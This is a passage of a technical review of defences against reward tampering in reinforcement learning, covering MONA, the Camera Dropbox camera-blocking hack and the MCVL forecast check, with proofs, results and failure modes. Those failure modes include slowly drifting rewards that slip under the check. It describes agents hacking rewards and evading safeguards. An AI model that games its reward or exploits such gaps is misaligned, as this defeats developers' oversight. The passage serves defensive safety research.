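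Farquhar and colleagues extend the approval approach with MONA, a method that trains each action on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval of its likely future usefulness, and ignores later rewards. In their Camera Dropbox gridworld, an agent should push one box into a hole, but it can score twice by blocking a camera. Agents that optimized over a long horizon learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not.

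MONA would remove the robot's reason to walk ten steps to the button, as long as the overseer did not approve of the walk. It would not stop the robot from pressing a button within reach, because the false reward would arrive immediately. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not prevent such single-step hacks.

They also found that basing approval on outcomes can bring back the reward hacking that approval is meant to prevent. In a loan-approval task, they let a frozen model finish each episode and used the result as approval for the trained model's earlier action. The trained model learned to hack the reward by influencing the frozen one. An audit can safely measure outcomes if its results do not reach the agent as reward.

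Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the exact approval signal with a learned one, based on predicted probabilities of intended behavior and of hacking. With the best learned version, the agent showed no reward hacking but behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. It had trained for 1,536 steps, whereas the original experiments used about a million, so it may have avoided hacking only because it had not learned much.

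None of these experiments combines planning with a reward head that keeps training on recorded rewards. A developer could fill this gap by adding two runs to the planted-button test of DreamerV3. The first would use a 1% audit to hold back sequences that raise an alarm. The second would take the same number of measurements in the states with the highest predicted rewards.

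## Forecasting the effect of a transition before learning from it

An audit needs a second measurement that the agent cannot corrupt, and developers do not always have one. Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), which Opryshko and colleagues tested in the seven environments with planted faults, does not need this second measurement. Before the agent stores a surprising transition, MCVL estimates how learning from it would change the agent's behavior. If the agent's present reward model and critic score the changed behavior lower than the current behavior, MCVL discards the transition.

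Current-reward-function optimization chooses actions with the present reward function, so it offers no protection once an accident has changed that function. MCVL also uses the present reward function to decide what the agent may learn from.

### The check, step by step

MCVL wraps around any learner that trains a value function on stored transitions. Opryshko and colleagues applied it to the same DDQN and TD3 learners as in their unprotected runs, and added a separate reward model that learns to predict recorded rewards. Each new transition goes through up to four steps:

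1. **Compare.** MCVL compares the recorded reward with the reward model's prediction. If they differ by less than a threshold δ, the agent stores the transition without further checks.
2. **Forecast.** Otherwise MCVL makes two copies of the learner's networks and trains both for the same number of updates. One copy trains on the replay buffer alone, and the other trains on the buffer plus the new transition. The agent's own networks do not change.
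3. **Score.** MCVL runs the two resulting policies from the same starting states and scores them with the agent's present reward model and critic.
4. **Decide.** If the policy that learned from the new transition scores at least as high as the other, the agent stores the transition. If not, MCVL discards it and resets the environment.

The score of one rollout of n steps is

Ĝ = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

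where R is the reward model and Q is the critic, which here takes an action as well as a state. MCVL averages this over k rollouts. The copies learn from recorded rewards, but the score contains only predicted ones. A false reading can therefore change what the second copy does without changing how MCVL scores it.

When the robot first presses the button, the recorded reward is 5 but the predicted reward is about 0, and this mismatch triggers a check. One copy of the policy trains on the press and learns to walk to the button and hold it, while the other trains without the press and keeps working. Over a long rollout with a discount of 0.99, the current reward model scores the first copy near 0 and the second about 10, so MCVL discards the press.

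MCVL's forecast is designed to exaggerate the effect that one transition would normally have on the agent. MCVL adds the new transition to every batch, so in Box Moving the second copy trains on it 500 times, while uniform sampling from the full buffer would replay it about 16 times in 500 updates. Adding it to every batch makes the comparison less dependent on chance.

The settings vary with the environment:

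| Environment | Updates per copy | Rollouts per policy | Steps per rollout | Threshold δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 500 | 20 | 30 | 0.05 |
| Absent Supervisor | 5,000 | 20 | 30 | 0.05 |
| Tomato Watering | 5,000 | 100 | 30 | 0.05 |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 7,500 | 20 | 30 | 0.05 |
| Reacher | 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 0.05 |
| Ant and HalfCheetah | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 2.0 |

Several details of the procedure came from early failures. At first, Opryshko and colleagues trained only one copy, with the new transition, and compared it with the current policy. The copy sometimes scored higher because it had trained for longer, which hid the harm. They also found that MCVL could miss a second tampered transition in the same episode. Once the first had been rejected, the buffer contained no path from the starting state to the second, so the copy could not learn to reach it. Resetting the environment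 after each rejection avoids this. For a physical robot, they suggest returning it to a safe state or switching off learning until the episode ends.

### What the guarantees cover

Let J(π) be the true return of policy π, measured with the intended reward, and Ĵ(π) the score that MCVL gives it. Call the forecast policy that learned from the transition π⁺ and the other one π⁰. Suppose that both scores are within ε of the true returns. Then:

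- **Safety.** If learning from the transition lowers the true return by more than 2ε, MCVL rejects it.
- **Permissiveness.** If learning from it raises the true return by more than 2ε, MCVL accepts it.
- **Bounded degradation.** If MCVL accepts a transition, learning from it lowers the true return by at most 2ε.

The proof of safety takes one line. If J(π⁺) < J(π⁰) − 2ε, then

Ĵ(π⁺) ≤ J(π⁺) + ε < J(π⁰) − ε ≤ Ĵ(π⁰)

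so π⁺ has the lower score. Reversing the signs proves permissiveness, and bounded degradation restates safety from the other side. When the true change is smaller than 2ε, MCVL may decide either way.

The size of ε depends on the two networks behind the score. Let ε_R be the reward model's largest error and ε_Q the critic's. If the rollouts use the true dynamics and there are enough of them to average out chance,

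ε ≤ ε_R(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿε_Q

With a discount of 0.95, 30 rollout steps, a reward error of 0.01 and a value error of 0.2, this gives

15.7 × 0.01 + 0.215 × 0.2 ≈ 0.157 + 0.043 = 0.20

MCVL therefore rejects any transition that would lower the true return by more than about 0.40. The rollout length doesn't affect this limit in this example, because the value error equals ε_R/(1 − γ). Longer rollouts lower the limit when the value error is larger. With a value error of 1, the limit is 2 with no rollout steps, 0.74 with 30 and 0.41 with 100.

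With a discount of 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 and a value error of 1, the limit for the robot is 2. A robot that gives up its work for the button loses about 10, so the guarantee covers that case. A robot that makes a single detour per episode loses only 1.9, which is just under the limit, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

The assumption about ε is hard to meet where it matters most. If the reward model already predicts 5 at the button, where the intended reward is 0, then ε_R is at least 5 and the bound exceeds the most the robot could lose. The bound also applies to each transition separately. A hundred accepted transitions could each lower the return by almost 2ε, and the proof does not limit the total. For a single check, however, the bound is probably too cautious, because MCVL scores both policies with the same networks from the same starting states and many of the errors cancel.

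### Accepting a legitimate surprise

The simplest example of the check uses Box Moving, an environment where the agent should step on arrows that push a box up and avoid those that push it down. When the box reaches the top, it returns to the center. The agent first trains in a safe variant without the faulty cell, where it learns that moving the box up earns reward.

In the full variant, the agent can step on the bottom cell and record a false reward of 5. The copy that trains on this transition learns to return to the cell repeatedly, which takes it over the down-arrows. The other copy alternates between two up-arrows. The current reward model has not been trained on the false reward and predicts reward for moving the box up, so the first copy scores lower and MCVL discards the transition.

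In the control version, the reward of 5 is at the top and collecting it is harmless. The reading is just as surprising and triggers the same check, but the copy that learns from it still does the task, so its score does not fall. MCVL rejected none of these transitions, and the agent learned the best policy.

Whether MCVL accepts an update therefore depends on what the new reward displaces. This is a weakness when a genuine reward competes with the old task, as with the new task worth 0.3 per step that a frozen reward head would ignore. A copy that learns the new task stops doing the old one, so the present reward model scores it near 0 and MCVL rejects the improvement. The permissiveness guarantee does not prevent this, because the new task raises the true return by only 20. At a discount of 0.99, a reward error of 0.3 allows an ε of 30, which puts the guarantee's limit at 60.

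### Results and running time

Opryshko and colleagues trained ten agents with different random seeds in each environment. In all seven environments, the agents with MCVL ended up performing the intended task about as well, on average, as agents trained on the intended reward. In Box Moving, Absent Supervisor and Tomato Watering, they reached this level sooner. This may be because rejecting transitions with large early effects on behavior makes learning steadier, but the experiments did not test this explanation.

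Two of the ten Ant agents and one of the ten HalfCheetah agents trained with MCVL ended up performing worse than the worst agent trained on the intended reward in the same environment. The HalfCheetah average was also slightly lower with MCVL than with training on the intended reward, though within the margin of error. This may be because MCVL rejected some legitimate transitions or because the resets interrupted training.

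How much the forecasts contribute to the benefit is less clear. Freezing a clean reward model, without any check, did as well as MCVL in five of the seven environments. Absent Supervisor provides the best evidence for the check, since performance collapsed with the frozen model and stayed high with MCVL. The two methods are not comparable in Tomato Watering, because MCVL used an extra model of the environment that the frozen-model agents lacked.

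Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as with the unprotected learner:

| Environment | TD3 alone | TD3 with MCVL | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 75 minutes | 135 minutes | 1.8 |
| Ant | 68 minutes | 206 minutes | 3.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 65 minutes | 272 minutes | 4.2 |

Each check in these environments takes 20,000 updates plus the scoring rollouts. At ordinary training speed, the updates for one check in Ant would take about 1.4 minutes, so the extra 138 minutes would allow very roughly a hundred checks in a million steps. The method is practical only because checks are rare, since checking every transition would add 20,000 updates per step.

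### Variations on the check

Opryshko and colleagues changed one part of the procedure at a time in Box Moving:

| Variation | Result |
|---|---|
| Check every transition, not only surprising ones | About as good as the standard method, but slower |
| Discard every surprising reward without a forecast | The agent doesn't reach the best policy |
| Compare the policy before and after each gradient step | Doesn't reliably prevent tampering |
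| Store rejected transitions with a large negative reward | Less effective than discarding them |
| Train the copies too briefly | Tampering develops more slowly but still develops |
| Skip training on clean data | No better than the unprotected learner |
| Score with a learned transition model | As good as training on the intended reward |

Discarding every surprising transition fails because genuine progress is also surprising. Punishment fails too, because the penalized transitions stay in the buffer, where they discourage both the agent and the copies used for forecasting from pursuing the exploit. The next time the agent records a false reward, the copy that trains on it may not pursue the exploit, in which case its score doesn't drop and MCVL accepts the transition.

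The agent needed surprisingly little clean data to avoid tampering. Some runs avoided it after 100 steps of training in the safe variant, and all did after 300, although most had not yet learned the best policy for that variant. Box Moving is tiny, so these counts are weak evidence of how much clean data an agent would need in larger environments.

The learned transition model was a small network that predicted the next observation. It trained on 50 episodes of random behavior and then stayed fixed. It did not have to be exact, because both policies run in the same model and MCVL only has to rank them correctly. In the other environments, the scoring rollouts used the real simulator.

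### Why a one-step check comes too late

For the robot, comparing the policy before and after each update would be an unreliable substitute for a forecast, though it seems easier, because the evaluator would change along with the behavior it is supposed to evaluate.

Suppose each update raises the predicted reward at the button by 0.01, and the policy always follows the best plan. Up to a prediction of 0.11, the robot stays at work, so the policies before and after each update are identical and every update passes. The next update raises the prediction to 0.12 and sends the robot to the button. Under the reward model from just before this update, holding the button is worth 9.95 and working is worth 10, a gap that noise could easily hide. Under the model from just after it, holding the button is worth 10.9, more than working. A full forecast compares the same two policies while the reward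 model still predicts 0 at the button, so the gap is 10.

In practice the policy lags behind the critic, which makes the one-step check worse. Opryshko and colleagues also show that a longer forecast does not make the scores noisier. If a single rollout's score has standard deviation σ and each average is taken over k rollouts, the variance of the difference between the two averages is at most 2σ²/k, however long the copies train. With 20 rollouts per average, the standard deviation of the difference is at most about a third of σ. Longer training usually widens the true difference, which makes it easier to detect.

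Liu and colleagues found a similar mismatch with PPO in a simulated moon landing. Two steps that helped to stabilize the lander looked harmful when judged by their effect within one round of training, but were beneficial over several rounds. Their estimate, RL-IF, tracks how a small change Δ in the network's weights carries through later updates. Considering only the effect on the weights, each update turns it into

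(I − ηH)Δ

where η is the learning rate, H contains the second derivatives of the loss on that batch, and I is the identity matrix. MCVL could perhaps use this to save time by training only the copy without the new transition, then estimating what adding the transition would have done. Several candidates could share that one copy. Nobody appears to have tried this. It would be least reliable for a transition that completely changes the policy, because the estimate assumes a small effect.

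### Where the method fails

MCVL needs clean initial data, because without it the reward model cannot distinguish progress at the task from tampering. Besides fault-free copies of the environment and data from random behavior, Opryshko and colleagues suggest using simpler tasks, filtered recordings and human demonstrations. If the first reward model is badly wrong, MCVL can preserve that model's errors by rejecting the data that would correct them.

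For the same reason, MCVL does not help once the reward model and critic assign high value to an exploit. If they assign high value to hitting the targets in the racing boat's lagoon, a policy that circles there scores well. Mistakenly accepting one tampered transition can have the same effect. After the robot stores it, training moves the reward model's prediction at the button toward 5. Once the prediction is within δ of 5, later presses no longer trigger a check.

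The check can miss small faults from the start. If the developer scales the robot's rewards so that 5 becomes 1, a threshold of 0.05 corresponds to 0.25 on the original scale. A button that gives 0.2 per step on the original scale would pass unchecked, although this is twice the reward for the robot's work. A sensor that drifts upward slowly could add even more reward without triggering the check, since the reward model would adjust to each small rise before the next one.

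The jammed button from the earlier example poses a different problem if the fault survives the reset. The robot then returns to the sink and records a reward of 5.1 for ordinary work. A copy that learns from this reading does more work at the sink. The present reward model scores that behavior well, so MCVL probably accepts the copy, which lets the false reward into the reward model.

In Tomato Watering, the bucket makes the tomatoes look watered to the agent, so a rollout based on the agent's observations would show watered tomatoes too. MCVL prevented tampering there only when it used a transition model that tracked the tomatoes' real condition. The developers supplied this model, so the result depends on outside information, much as an audit does.

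The check is also less reliable in unfamiliar situations. When Opryshko and colleagues increased the number of supervisors in Absent Supervisor from one to ten, a purely visual change, MCVL detected harmful transitions less consistently because the predicted rewards had become inaccurate. Removing two walls after the clean training had a similar effect, even though the agent learned to use the new, safer path.

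Finally, MCVL does not prevent accidents. It leaves exploration unchanged, and the agent learns nothing from a discarded transition, not even to avoid repeating it. If pressing the button does physical damage, each new accident repeats that damage.

### What would change in a Dreamer-type agent

No published work appears to test MCVL on an agent that plans with a learned world model. The rest of this section is inference from how MCVL and DreamerV3 work.

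DreamerV3's reward head, critic and policy all take as input the model state computed by the world model. If forecasting involves training a copy of the whole agent, the copy's world model may encode the same scene differently. The current reward head then cannot reliably score the copy's states, and the copy's policy cannot reliably act on the current world model's states.

A developer could keep the world model fixed during the forecast and train only copies of the reward head, critic and policy. But the fixed model has never trained on a pressed button and may encode it as bare wall. In that case, the copied reward head cannot distinguish the button from bare wall, the copied policy does not change, and MCVL stores the press. After the press has passed the check, later training could teach the world model to recognize the button.

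Another option is to exchange images. The present world model would predict the next scene as an image, and the copy would encode that image with its own network and choose an action. This keeps the two sets of states separate, but it is slower and works only if the images show everything relevant.

**Short scoring rollouts.** DreamerV3 uses imagined rollouts of 15 steps with a discount of 0.997, so the critic's estimate at the end has a weight of 0.997¹⁵, or 96%. In the worked example, with 30 steps and a discount of 0.95, the weight was 21%. The critic estimates the value of continuing with the agent's present policy. If a forecast policy walks ten steps to the button and holds it for five, the critic's estimate is therefore for a robot that then goes back to work. The score drops by only about 2.4, while the true loss from holding the button indefinitely is 33. The policies are still ranked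 correctly, but small errors in the critic could reverse the ranking. Reducing the critic's weight to 21% would take more than 500 imagined steps, over which errors in the world model would accumulate.

**Errors in the ranking.** *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, if the set of policies is rich enough, a world model that is wrong enough to affect any ranking will put some pair of policies in the wrong order. This holds even among nearly optimal policies. By its rule of thumb, the real environment and the model cannot disagree about a pair by more than about

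δ_T/(1 − γ)²

in both directions, multiplied by the range of rewards, where δ_T is the largest error in the next-state probabilities. If the clean reward head's predictions range from 0 to 0.1, an error of 0.1% allows a disagreement of about 1 at a discount of 0.99 and about 11 at 0.997. The policies that MCVL compares are also likely to visit the very places where the world model has the least data.

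DreamerV3 would have to keep a surprising sequence out of its queue until the check finishes. If MCVL rejects the sequence, the agent could still store the images and actions but leave the rewards out of the reward head's and critic's losses. The world model would then learn what a pressed button looks like from an unbroken sequence, without learning the false reward.

Each check, with two copies trained for 5,000 updates each, would add roughly a third to the robot's training time, because the robot's entire run of a million steps, at a replay ratio of 32, has only about 31,000 updates. In the Atari experiments of Hafner and colleagues, 1.5 million updates took 7.7 days on one graphics processor, or about 8,100 an hour. At that speed, a check would take about an hour and a quarter. Fewer updates per copy may be enough, because DreamerV3's batches are much larger than DDQN's. But the copy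 has to learn the false reward before its policy can practice in imagined rollouts, and a forecast that ends too early makes the transition look harmless. The reward head also misses many genuine rare rewards, and every miss would trigger another check.
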